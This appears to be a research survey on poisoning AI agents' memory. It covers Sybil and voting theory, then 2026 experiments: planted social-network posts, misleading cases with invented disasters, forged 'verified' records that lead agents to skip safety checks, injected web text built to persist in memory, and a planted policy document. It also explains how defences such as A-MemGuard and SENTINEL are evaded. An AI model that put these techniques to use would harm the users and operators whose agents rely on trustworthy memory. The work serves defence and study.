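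A small example supports the slides. Suppose the owner gives the attacker 2 units of trust and a rival 1 unit, and the attacker passes 2 units on to the rival. The rival scores 3 and the attacker 2. If the attacker withdraws that support, the rival drops to 1 and the attacker moves ahead, though its own score is still 2.

Stannat and colleagues point out a weakness that matters more for promotion: each Sybil identity can have a modest score while their total grows without limit. An agent that added up the scores of everyone who reported a pattern would be open to attack even if no Sybil outranked its creator. It would have to cap the group's combined contribution, for instance by measuring the flow that reaches all the reporters together.

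Hopcroft and Sheldon call Cheng and Friedman's requirement very strong because it rules out any gain in rank. Their own method scores a page by the chance that someone following random links reaches it before starting again. If that person always starts from a fixed set of trusted pages, an attacker gains nothing by creating new identities. EigenTrust and some other defences similarly start from trusted members.

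### Voting when anyone can vote twice

Voting theorists have asked which rules remain safe if people can vote under several names. Conitzer, in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, looked for rules that treat all the options alike and under which nobody ever gains by casting extra votes or by staying away. Every such rule has the same form. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, the rule picks that one, and if they don't all agree, it tosses a coin.

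When the choice is between promoting a pattern and leaving it out, unanimous voters get what they want, at least when the rule doesn't pick at random. If a thousand vote for promotion and one votes against, a coin flip decides. With three options, an option that every voter ranks first wins at most two thirds of the time, because one of the three possible pairs doesn't include it.

A voting rule that is completely safe against false names must therefore ignore nearly all the information in the size of a majority. A designer might reasonably accept some manipulation in exchange for a rule that responds to evidence. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer also note that the negative results assume extra votes are free, and they study rules for when each extra vote has a cost.

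### Epistemic Sybil resistance

All of these results concern identities, but one person can make several separate observations, and several people can pass on the same one. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines the problem in terms of evidence instead. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports that a system has already accepted, and Z a further report. Z is an *epistemic Sybil extension* if

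I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning Z would reduce uncertainty about Θ on average for someone who already has R. If it is zero, Z adds no information about Θ beyond R, regardless of who wrote Z or how original its wording is. The definition covers honest retelling as well as attacks.

A method of combining reports is *epistemic-Sybil-resistant* if adding such a report never changes its conclusion. Whether a method can achieve this depends on what information it is given besides the reports, which Bara calls its side-information interface. The weakest interface provides only the reports. Stronger ones add the original sources each report draws on (its evidence roots), how one report was derived from another, or a full statistical model of how the reports depend on one another.

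#### Theorem 1

Bara's main theorem shows that the reports alone can't always reveal whether they rest on separate observations. Suppose Θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a report is correct with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Two reports arrive and both are 1. In one world the second report is a copy of the first, and the right degree of belief that Θ is 1 is simply *p*. In the other world the reports are independent, and the right degree of belief is

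*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

For *p* = 0.7, these come to 0.70 and about 0.845. A method that uses only the reports gets the same input in both worlds and has to give one answer. In at least one world, that answer will be off by at least half the gap, about 0.072. Randomising doesn't reduce this error on average, and knowing *p* doesn't help either, since the theorem already assumes the method is given *p*.

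The same argument applies to the three reports at the start of this section, but the gap is larger. The right answer is about 5% if the reports are copies and 56% if they are independent, so any single answer is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

So no method that uses only reports can both exclude every copy and give every independent confirmation its proper weight. If the rate of copying is known, a method can still give good estimates overall by averaging over the two cases, as in the calculation with a 10% chance of a common source. This fails against an attacker, because the attacker decides how often copying happens.

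#### Positive results

The paper also shows that if a system can establish that a report came only from reports it already has, with nothing relevant added, ordinary Bayesian updating gives the new report no weight. No matter how many reports derive from a body of evidence, together they can't contain more information about Θ than the evidence did. Bara calls this the no-minting principle.

It would be a mistake to conclude that reports with a common source always count as one. Each reader of a badly written bug report may notice something different. Bara models this with a source whose error has variance σ² and readers who each add their own error with variance ν². The precision of *m* readings combined is then

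1 / (σ² + ν²/*m*).

More readings of the same source average out the readers' errors but don't reduce the error in the source, so precision approaches a limit of 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the source's error. When each reading comes from a separate source, precision grows in proportion to the number of readings. If readers of the same source also tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one language model might, the limit is even lower.

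Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about invented companies and used figures for three segments to work out each company's quarterly revenue, which the memos did not state directly. The memos were somewhat inaccurate. One method of combining the answers treated them all as independent, and another accounted for which answers came from the same memo.

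Each method produced intervals that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The first method's intervals did so 94% of the time with one answer, but only 26% of the time with 32 answers from one memo, because they had narrowed as if the answers came from 32 separate memos. The second method's rate stayed between 85% and 94%. With 16 answers from 16 different memos, the two methods performed the same, so the shared source caused the failure rather than the number of answers.

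The second method fell short because the model's reading errors were strongly correlated, at about 0.72. A version that corrected for this stayed between 94% and 95%, though Bara treats it as exploratory. With Bara's estimates in the formula, three readings of one memo provide only as much evidence as about 1.1 independent reports, and 32 readings as much as about 1.2. By this estimate, an agent that rereads the same page in three sessions and counts three observations greatly overstates its evidence.

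### Clone robustness and similar wording

Clone-robust aggregation uses the similarity between reports to keep exact or near duplicates from gaining extra influence through their number, according to Bara's description of Berriaud and Wattenhofer's 2026 work. This works against someone who pastes the same text three times.

The similarity of reports doesn't always show whether they share an origin. Three developers who hit the same error may all paste the same message, and a clone-robust method would then give them little more weight than one developer. But it would give an attacker who writes three different accounts of an invented error the weight of three developers.

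Bara tested a simple method of this type, which grouped answers by the similarity of their written explanations and counted each group once. The experiment varied the wording of the explanations separately from the number of memos behind them. With four answers, changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

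No setting of the similarity threshold worked. At every setting, the method either merged at least 85% of the pairs from different memos or split at least 85% of the pairs from the same memo. Bara made the wording misleading on purpose and tested one grouping method on one kind of task, so ordinary text may be easier. An attacker would also make the wording misleading on purpose, though, so for inflated evidence this is the more relevant test. (Methods that detect copying from shared errors or timing use more than similarity.)

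### Which assumptions hold for an agent reading the web

The factor of 125 requires the reports to be independent, which is the least realistic of the assumptions. Writers copy from one another's web pages, and developers with the same problem often read the same answer to it. Even if the writers are independent, a single model reads all their reports, so wording that misleads it once may well mislead it again. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents edit together, raises the same problem for agents that review each other's work. If the agents share a model, their judgements are correlated, so adding reviewers helps less than it would with people.

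Douceur's assumption that no authority certifies identities holds for the open web in practice, though not strictly. Websites and domain registrars control who gets an account or an address, but they seldom guarantee one per person. Inside a company, the staff directory comes close to listing one identity per person. An agent can therefore count authors with some confidence if it reads only a private repository, but not if it reads public issue threads.

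Reputation functions don't have to be symmetric. Asymmetric ones need a starting point, and a personal agent has one in its owner, whose word can count for more than a stranger's. OpenClaw's origin check is an extreme case because it gives no weight to anyone but the owner as a source of rules. This also prevents the agent from learning a rule from three honest strangers.

Bara's corrections assume that the system knows the evidence roots. An agent can record which page a claim came from, but the page's author may have taken it from somewhere else without mentioning it. An attacker can also create new roots by opening three issue threads from three accounts, which would have separate origins in any log the agent could keep. Bara lists this among the framework's limits, along with the incentive to hide common ancestry once a system rewards independence. Provenance would expose retelling, including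 the agent's own restatements of what it remembers, but it would expose a patient attacker only if something outside the log connected the accounts.

These results all concern combining others' reports, but an agent can sometimes check a claim itself. If three threads contain the claim that a project builds only with a certain tool, a coding agent can try the build without it. The outcome is new evidence that doesn't depend on how many people posted, provided the attacker doesn't also control the code the agent runs. Many rules an attacker would want can't be tested this way, because they concern what the agent should do, such as where to send a log file or whose approval to skip.

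## Experiments in which planted agreement or precedent shaped memory

The calculations above assume an agent that weighs reports by Bayes' rule. Language models don't do this explicitly, so experiments are needed to find out how planted reports change what an agent remembers. Five research groups tested this in 2026. One group presented a false claim alongside accounts that agreed with it, and another supplied a batch of misleading cases. Two groups forged records of past experience, and the fifth planted web pages whose text was designed to persist in memory.

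### Agreement on a replica social network

OpenClaw's heartbeat feature wakes the agent at regular intervals to check email, messages and other sources. In the version of 24 January 2026, the heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's conversation, so anything the agent read in the background could still be in its input when the user next asked for something. By default, the chat window didn't show this background reading. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether false claims read during a heartbeat could affect the user's later tasks in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*.

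The experiment used a copy of Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network used mostly by AI agents, so that agents on the real site wouldn't see the false posts. Five OpenClaw agents took part, all running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but each with a different written personality: Bold, Cheerful, Curious, Wise or Skeptical.

The nine false posts covered versions of real software with known security flaws, invented financial services with hidden weaknesses, and academic papers that don't exist. None gave the agent an instruction. After an agent read a post during a heartbeat, the researchers asked it a related question, such as which software version to install. The attack success rate was the share of answers that relied on the false claim without mentioning the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

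In the first experiment, the post's author was either a community moderator or an ordinary member. The comments either all supported the claim or included at least one that expressed doubt.

The highest overall rate was 61%, for the Bold agent when a moderator wrote the post and every comment supported it. Under the same conditions, the rate was 58% for Cheerful, 50% for Curious and Wise, and 17% for Skeptical. The average across the five agents was 47%.

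Agreement mattered more than authority. A moderator's post had much less influence once a comment raised doubts, while an ordinary member's post with unanimous support still misled the agents fairly often. Zhang and colleagues compare this to human conformity, in which visible agreement can override a person's own judgement. A simpler possible explanation is that a doubting comment, besides breaking the unanimity, gives the agent information against the claim. The researchers didn't vary the number of supporting comments (their published examples have four each), so the experiment can't show whether more comments are more persuasive.

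Agreement is also easier for an attacker to fake than authority, because anyone can open several accounts and have them support one another, while becoming a moderator takes some effort. But the result suggests that one honest objection can help a lot, as long as the attacker can't delete it.

A counter like the one in pskoett's skill would probably record such a thread as a single observation, because the agent reads it once. The agreement makes the agent more likely to accept the claim before any counting starts.

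Access to web search barely helped in this experiment, lowering the average rate from 47% to 44%. The agents could decide whether to search, and some that did still trusted the post. On financial questions, the Bold agent's rate rose from 67% to 92%, though each figure seems to come from only 12 answers.

### From one session to the next

To test whether the claims could reach lasting memory, the researchers used posts with a moderator as author and unanimous support. The agents read a post and did some unrelated tasks. The researchers then varied how strongly they asked the agents to save what they had learned, from no request at all to an explicit instruction to review the session and put useful findings in MEMORY.md. No request mentioned the false claim. Finally, they started a new session and asked the related question.

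They repeated this with a more realistic feed. The planted post was one of 20, and further harmless posts kept arriving. OpenClaw also trimmed older material from the agent's input, as it normally does. The table gives average rates for both versions.

| User's request to save | Single post: claim saved | Misled later, no search | Misled later, with search | One post in 20: claim saved | Misled later, no search | Misled later, with search |
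|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 11% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 22% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| Instruction to update MEMORY.md | 91% | 76% | 42% | 29% | 18% | 11% |

When the user didn't ask the agent to save anything, the claim never reached memory or affected a later session. The later errors in the other rows therefore came from the saved notes and were not errors the model would have made without them.

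Each figure appears to be based on 45 runs, so a difference of only two runs was enough to lower the save rate in the mixed feed from 18% to 13% when the request became stronger.

With the strongest request and no search, the single post got into memory in 41 runs and misled the agent in 34 of them (83%). In the mixed feed, it got into memory in 13 runs and misled the agent in 8 of them (62%). The harmless posts helped mainly by keeping the claim out of memory, and did less to stop the agent from using a claim it had saved.

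Search helped more in a new session than in the original one. With the single post and the strongest request, it reduced the rate from 73% to 20% for the financial services, but only from 80% to 60% for software. This is odd, because public security advisories describe the software flaws, while the financial services don't exist. Perhaps the agents became cautious when they found no trace of a service.

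The tested version of OpenClaw predates dreaming and had no promotion threshold. Claims entered lasting memory because the user asked the agent to save things. Current versions promote notes automatically every night, but they score candidates and check their origin, so today's save rates could be higher or lower than those in the table. In February 2026, after the experiments, a developer proposed removing from the session transcript any heartbeats that needed no action. Zhang and colleagues argue that this would still leave background reading and user requests in a shared session. Their results come from one small model, and they tested none of the defences they suggest, such as running the heartbeat in a separate session.

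### Cases that are correct but untypical

An agent can also learn a bad rule from examples that contain no obvious falsehood. *OEP* (Obsessive Experience Poisoning; Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that condense recent cases into a rule and apply it to later tasks. The attacker is a hostile user, and the agent carries what it learns into other sessions.

A full planted case combined a problem, a worked solution, and an invented disaster that results from handling the problem differently. The solution was meant to be correct for an unusual problem but to use a method that fails on ordinary ones. In one published example, the agent concluded that it must check the weather before booking any travel, and checked it even for an indoor business meeting.

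Not all of the cases fully fit this description. One published medical example treats the textbook answer as a fatal mistake, which a knowledgeable reviewer might have noticed.

For each subject, the researchers put ten cases into the agent's history before consolidation, eight describing failures and two describing successes. They then gave the agent 350 ordinary questions in mathematics, 350 in medicine, and 114 tasks that required software tools. An attack succeeded if the agent got a mathematics or medicine question wrong that it would otherwise have got right, or took unnecessary steps in a tool task.

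They also tested versions of the cases with parts missing. These results are for GPT-4o:

| Content of the planted cases | Mathematics: harmful rule formed | Mathematics: attack success | Medicine: attack success | Tools: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 12% | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| Problem and solution | 19% | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Problem, solution and invented consequence | 77% | 59% | 52% | 72% |

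If all three versions used ten cases, as the description of the method implies, the amount of repetition was the same in each row, and a promotion threshold would not have distinguished between them. Success in mathematics still ranged from 9% to 59%, so repetition by itself had little effect here.

In mathematics, the attack success rate was about three quarters of the rate at which the harmful rule formed, whichever version the researchers used. Once the rule existed, the agent followed it about equally often with each version, so the invented consequence seems to have worked mainly by getting the agent to write the rule.

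#### The attacker's share of the evidence

Wang and colleagues also mixed the planted cases with ordinary ones to which the planted method didn't apply. The attack had little effect when only a small share of the cases were planted, but its success rose steeply with that share and was highest when there were no ordinary cases. The main results probably come from this most favourable setting, since the ten planted cases are the only ones the researchers describe adding to the history.

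A plain count would be the same for three planted cases among four as for three among forty, although this experiment suggests that three among forty are much less likely to mislead the agent.

The agents in these tests consolidated the planted cases into a general rule, which made the attack stronger. When the researchers let the agent read the cases directly instead, the attack's success rate fell from 59% to 47% in mathematics, from 52% to 34% in medicine and from 72% to 65% in the tool tasks. The effect also lasted, with the rate for tool tasks still at 72% after 50 ordinary queries.

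#### Results on OpenClaw

The tests on OpenClaw used GPT-5.4 and a learning skill that the researchers wrote themselves. They show that an agent with such a skill can learn harmful rules, but they don't cover dreaming or its thresholds.

With ordinary learning, the agent answered 99% of the mathematics questions correctly, and the attack reduced this to 29%. In medicine, accuracy fell from 93% to 69%. The agent still completed 96% of the tool tasks, but it needed an average of 3.1 steps instead of 1.3.

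Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow the lessons more faithfully. Some results support this. In mathematics, the attack succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-4o and 31% against the smaller GPT-4o mini. But in medicine, GPT-5.4 lost 24 percentage points of accuracy, while GPT-4o lost 44 in the researchers' simple agent. The two models ran in different software, so this comparison is inconclusive.

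#### Two proposed defences

One of the defences that Wang and colleagues propose has the agent look for a wider range of cases before it turns a lesson into a rule. The other has several agents debate the lesson first. An appendix reports how often the attack still succeeded:

| Defence | Mathematics | Medicine | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| Search for more cases | 37% | 27% | 46% |
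| Debate between agents | 29% | 21% | 31% |

Debate cut the rates by half or more. The appendix doesn't report how often either defence blocks a useful lesson, which a designer would need to know before adopting one. The debating agents might share blind spots if they use the same model.

Searching for more cases addresses the problem more directly, because ordinary cases show where the planted method fails. This works for mathematics and medicine, which have plenty of other problems to draw on, but it would be harder for a rule about one company's private software.

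Checking content for signs of malice was less effective. A language model inspected user inputs and memories for harmful instructions, factual errors and bad logic. On mathematics questions, this reduced the success rate of four other attacks to below 15%, but OEP still succeeded 40% of the time.

### Forged records that cite earlier ones

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, gave the attacker much more power. Their attack, FARMA, assumes that the attacker can write records directly into the agent's memory and label them as the agent's own verified work. The researchers argue that a compromised plug-in, a memory shared by several users or an insider could provide this access, but the success rates don't account for the difficulty of getting it.

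The attacker forges records showing that the agent has already completed a required safety check. They start with three and then add ten more, each citing the growing history as precedent. An agent that trusts its own records may then skip the check to avoid repeating work.

Each trial compared the agent's behaviour with an empty memory and with the forged records. An attack succeeded if the agent acted safely in the first run and did what the attacker wanted in the second. The table shows the success rates for GPT-4o mini in 50 trials of each task, without a defence and with each of three defences.

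| Task | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing medical records | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answering questions | 52% | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 48% | 38% | 0% |

FARMA also succeeded in every undefended trial of the medical task with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the lower rates in the other tasks to competing current evidence, which made even a long false history less persuasive. The question-answering agent could see two retrieved passages, and the shopping agent could see three product listings. The medical agent had to choose between importing the data directly and checking it first, with no other information to weigh against the forged history.

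The results can't show how much the ten later records contributed. The researchers mention that the first three could succeed alone, but not reliably. They give no success rate for this and didn't vary the number of later records.

#### A-MemGuard and the forged majority

A-MemGuard is a defence based on consensus. When the agent receives a task, the defence takes the relevant memories and works out the reasoning each one supports. It sets aside memories whose reasoning departs from the majority and lists them separately as mistakes to avoid.

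Suppose a search returns five records of earlier imports. If the agent performed a safety check in four of them and the fifth is a forgery in which no check was needed, the forgery stands out. But if four of the five are forgeries, the honest record stands out, and the defence may remove the only evidence against the attacker and store it as a mistake.

A-MemGuard counts each record as one vote, so an attacker who can add records can add votes. FARMA's later records add votes and also make the earlier ones look well established. A version of A-MemGuard that used a language model as judge did no better in the medical task, where FARMA still succeeded in every trial.

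However, the experiment may have been unusually hard on A-MemGuard. If the second run began with the same empty memory as the first, the forged records were the only ones there, so no consensus check could have found an honest majority. Testing an agent with hundreds of genuine records would be fairer, though an attacker would need a majority only among the records that a search returns.

#### SENTINEL

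The same researchers proposed SENTINEL, which screens memories in five steps. It looks for suspicious keywords, labels each record by its source, rejects records whose taint is too high, and checks for known malicious patterns. It then applies the Reasoning Guard, which combines five signs that a record of past reasoning may be forged.

In the medical task, the attack succeeded in every trial without the Reasoning Guard and in none when the guard was the only step. The provenance and taint steps made no difference because they relied on source labels that the attacker could choose. The attacker had labelled the forgeries as the agent's own work, which SENTINEL assigns a taint of zero.

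When a record cites a number of earlier runs, one of the guard's checks is whether the memory contains that many matching records. This can expose an invented number, but not one that the attacker has backed with enough forged records. The check would be much stronger if the guard used a log that the attacker couldn't write to.

SENTINEL rejected none of 326 honest records. But the researchers had compiled its list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's own templates, so the main tests measured how well the guard detected wording already on its list. When they paraphrased the forged records to avoid those phrases, the guard provided no significant protection, so the 0% in the table applies only to an attacker who doesn't adapt. They don't give a success rate for the paraphrased version.

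### Forged majorities in newer models

FARMA's tests used models from 2024. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026 and also changed the evidence from which the agent forms its memory. In one part of the benchmark, the agent condensed four records of past experience into a rule of at most 120 words. Either all four records were genuine, or three were forgeries that supported a different action. Nothing in the records indicated which were forged.

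The researchers counted only questions that an agent answered correctly both without memory and with a memory based on genuine records. On multiple-choice questions, the forged majority led to the wrong action at these rates:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% |

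The rates were similar when the agents answered in their own words. Newer models therefore don't reliably resist forged evidence, but they differ widely.

Much of the difference arises when the agent forms the rule. The memory supported the forged action for 24% of the questions with Claude Sonnet 5 and 59% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When it did, Sonnet 5 followed the memory 70% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 92%. This fits the results from OEP, where the invented consequence also seemed to have its effect mainly when the agent formed the rule.

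The attack also worked without consolidation. Pan and colleagues tested an agent that kept each record separately and retrieved the two most relevant ones for each question. It retrieved at least one forged record every time and took the wrong action in 110 of 219 cases.

#### Order as well as number

In another test, agents received six genuine records, three supporting each of two actions, so counting the records would have produced a tie. Only the order of the records varied. The agents updated their memory after each record, and when the misleading records came last, the six models took the wrong action between 37% and 95% of the time.

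The effect almost disappeared when the agent consolidated all six records together, with rates of 0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2% for Claude Sonnet 5. An attacker who can influence when an agent encounters records may therefore gain an advantage without adding any evidence. In these tests, consolidating in batches offered some protection.

#### Another test of A-MemGuard

Pan and colleagues also tested A-MemGuard, which they had to adapt because their agents don't retrieve memories in the way it requires. It did little against the three forgeries. The attack's success rate fell from 66% to 64% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and rose from 19% to 31% with Claude Sonnet 5.

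The details support the majority explanation. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, A-MemGuard set aside 27% of the records when all were genuine, but only 16% when three of the four were forged. Genuine records vary, so some look like outliers, while forgeries written for one purpose tend to agree. The defence worked much better against misleading order, reducing the rates from 57% to 21% and from 37% to 14%.

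### Repetition that the agent produces itself

An outside publisher may need only a few pages to produce many observations. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested planted web pages with hidden instructions. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, except that the text was also designed to survive in memory. In one version, the text made the agent return to the page during later tasks, so the agent kept bringing the planted text back into its own input.

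After 300 rounds of exposure, a searchable memory of 3,000 entries held about 240 copies of the planted text, compared with about 100 for simpler injections. A search that returned 50 entries typically included about 23 of the copies. A plain counter could count each copy as a separate observation.

Summarising the agent's history made this attack much less effective. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept the raw text, about 12% when it wrote reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it extracted lessons. OEP showed the opposite pattern. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues planted explicit commands, which an agent may discard as irrelevant when summarising, whereas OEP's cases resembled the experience an agent is supposed to learn from.

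In this study, the researchers used 3 rounds of exposure with one kind of memory and 300 with another, so the results can't show how much difference additional exposure makes.

### The missing test of a numeric threshold

These five studies show that agreement, misleading cases and forged precedent can change an agent's memory. None of them varies the number of planted observations while holding a promotion threshold fixed, so they don't measure how much protection a threshold of three provides.

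The results from the replica social network allow a rough estimate of how a promotion threshold would affect an attacker's chance of success. In the mixed feed, the strongest request led the agent to save the claim 29% of the time. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of recording a planted claim at each encounter, independently of the others, and always recognises repeats. If promotion required only one recorded observation, a single encounter would succeed 29% of the time. If it required three, three encounters would succeed only 2% of the time, but ten would succeed 59% of the time.

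At the 91% save rate for a single post, three encounters would be enough to reach the threshold 76% of the time. A threshold therefore protects best when the agent rarely records what strangers write and each stranger can reach it only a few times. This estimate assumes that each save is independent, but an agent that has already recorded a claim may be more likely to record it again, in which case the threshold would offer less protection.

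A direct test could give an agent with a published promotion rule, such as pskoett's, between zero and six planted reports. Researchers would need to measure separately how often the agent records a report, matches it to an earlier one, promotes the pattern and later follows the promoted rule. They could also vary the wording and the number of accounts to see whether either affects the count.

Such a test would need a comparison with honest repetition, which can cause problems too. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty*, the study in which GPT-5.4 rewrote its own lessons, Zhang and colleagues also gave agents a stream of nearly identical tasks. Although nothing was planted, the resulting memory overfitted those examples and worked poorly on others of the same task.

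If promotions were rare with two planted reports and common with three, the counter would be the main obstacle for an attacker. If the agent's behaviour changed gradually from the first report, the model would be responding to repetition regardless of the counter, and raising the threshold would protect the agent less than its designers expect.

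## Experiments on what consolidation does to a claim and its source

A counter can discount copies only if the record of each observation still includes its source. In the example of the three issue threads, the agent might write three notes, each stating that the project needs a certain setting. If the notes leave out who posted each thread and how sure they sounded, nobody can recover that information from the notes alone. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often consolidation loses it.

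### How a hedged remark becomes a fact

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave three memory stores a casual, second-hand remark that Alice, a fictional employee, had become an administrator. Her real clearance was "viewer", the lowest of four levels. Two of the stores, the memory products mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to extract facts from a conversation and save them as separate statements. The third kept each turn of the conversation word for word.

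mem0 and LangMem turned all five phrasings of the remark into a confident, dated statement that Alice was an administrator. The word-for-word store never did. Kwon also tried four different models for mem0's extraction step, and each removed the hedge from at least four of the five phrasings, so the fault doesn't lie with one product or one model.

The likely cause is the extraction task. A sentence such as "someone mentioned that Alice might be an administrator now" contains a claim, a source and a degree of doubt. A model that has to produce short, standalone facts tends to keep the claim and drop the rest. Retrieval doesn't seem to be the cause, because the numerical representations a store uses for search still differed between hedged and plain claims.

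*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found a similar loss even when the original text explicitly marked a claim as unverified. When five small open models compressed such claims into terse memory notes, 36% to 90% of the notes, depending on the model, presented the claim as settled. Ordinary summaries did this only 10% to 13% of the time, so shortening a text doesn't necessarily remove its caveats.

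Zep, a store designed to reconcile new information with old, did somewhat better. It keeps facts as a network of linked statements, and Kwon tested it with claims about twelve people. Zep never turned a claim marked "probably" into a plain fact, but it dropped the attribution from all twelve claims that named a source and turned eleven of twelve rumours into plain facts.

Lost hedges matter more when a system counts reports. Suppose a plain report multiplies the odds of a claim by 5, as in the earlier calculations, and a tentative one by only 2. Three independent tentative reports should multiply the odds by 8, which would raise a claim from 1% to about 7%. If the notes have lost the hedges, the agent will treat all three as plain reports, multiply the odds by 125 and arrive at 56%.

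### What later decisions depend on

Kwon then had five models decide whether to grant, deny or escalate Alice's requests. Given mem0's record, all five granted everything that an administrator could ask for, and so wrongly granted 72% of the requests.

In another test, Kwon skipped the store and put differently worded versions of the false claim directly into the models' input. The table shows how often each model wrongly granted a request. The 81% figure repeats because, with this mix of requests, a model that fully accepts the claim scores roughly that.

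| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Falsely attributed to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Described as a rumour | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
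| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models responded mainly to how confident the wording was and hardly at all to the source. So an agent that reads "a user states" in its own notes can't be relied on to give the claim less weight. Some hedges failed too. With "reportedly", four of the five models granted as many requests as with the plain statement. In the explanations Kwon examined, GPT-4o mini and Llama ignored the word, while Sonnet pointed out the weak evidence in 18 of 19 cases but still granted the request.

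Keeping the original words is therefore only a partial remedy. With the word-for-word store, Sonnet escalated Alice's requests, but the other four models granted as many as they had with mem0.

#### Labels and a second source

Adding an "unverified" label to mem0's record reduced wrongful grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%. Kwon's explanation is that the label doesn't change the confident sentence beside it, so a model can accept the sentence and ignore the label.

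An explicit instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrongful grants. But when Kwon repeated the test with a correct memory, all five models escalated every request. The memory was the only information that could settle the question, so the instruction left the models with no basis for a decision.

When Kwon gave three of the models a second source, a staff directory that listed Alice's real clearance, they decided every request correctly. The directory was accurate by design, so the result doesn't cover cases where an attacker also controls the second source. For promotion, the result favours checking a candidate rule against something outside the memory over adding a warning to the rule.

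Kwon also told the extraction model to preserve the speaker's degree of certainty. Wrongful grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent could still act on statements that had been confident from the start. This helps with honest hearsay, but an attacker can get around this instruction by writing confidently.

### Whether memory keeps the limits on a claim

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory preserves the distinction between a claim being true and its source having the right to decide the matter. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories from 50 customer-service cases. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, while in the other it comes from a tool's output, a third party or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. A later task calls for an action based on the claim. The action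 is correct if the user stated the claim and forbidden otherwise.

The benchmark consisted of seven types of upgrade. One, in which an external procedure becomes a standing rule, closely resembles the promotion of planted text. The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from products such as Mem0, LangMem and Letta, with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

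In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories implied more authority than the source had. The average rate was 17.8%, but this understates the problem because the total includes claims the agents left out. They omitted 74.0% of the unauthorised claims and kept only 8.2% with their limits intact, so claims that survived lost their limits about two thirds of the time. The one exception, GPT-5.5 with an older set of Mem0 instructions, omitted all 350 claims.

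A further test separated forgetting from careful recording. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Instruction to the memory writer | Unauthorised claims kept | Upgraded, share of all | Upgraded, share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever is durable and useful | 25% | 22% | 85% |
| Keep the marked claim | 84% | 56% | 67% |
| Keep the marked claim and its source | 83% | 10% | 12% |

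Promotion ensures that recurring claims are kept, so a system that promotes patterns may resemble the second row more than the first. Such a system loses the protection that forgetting provides by accident, and it needs to record sources instead.

#### Why labels worked better here

When the researchers supplied the claim without its source, the models couldn't tell forbidden actions from permitted ones, taking the forbidden action 50.3% of the time and the permitted one 49.4%. Stating the source in the text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate label classifying the memory's authority lowered it to 5.8%, while the rate of permitted actions rose to 53.9%.

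The labels differed from Kwon's, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the results. Kwon's labels warned that something might be wrong, while Zhan and colleagues' also marked which memories could support an action and which couldn't. A general warning did no better in their study than in Kwon's, cutting both forbidden and permitted actions to about 26%. Zhan and colleagues also used newer models, although GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action 33% of the time when given only the label.

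In a full run, one model assigned the labels by finding the message that supported each memory, and the software stored the labels with the memories. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and permitted ones went from 139 to 140. The run tested only one combination of models, and the labelling required the original conversation.

These labels record what kind of source a claim had, but not how many sources there were. Three bug reports from strangers would all be labeled unendorsed, whether one person or three wrote them.

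### How an uploaded document came to count as policy

In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that prepared business reports and shared a document store. The attacker could only upload a document. Each planted document resembled a company policy and led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules forbade.

The store didn't record who had supplied a document, so the planted one had the same standing as the 90 genuine documents. When an agent searched for the relevant rules, the results included the planted document, and the agent followed it as policy. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the document as its authority before it included the identifier.

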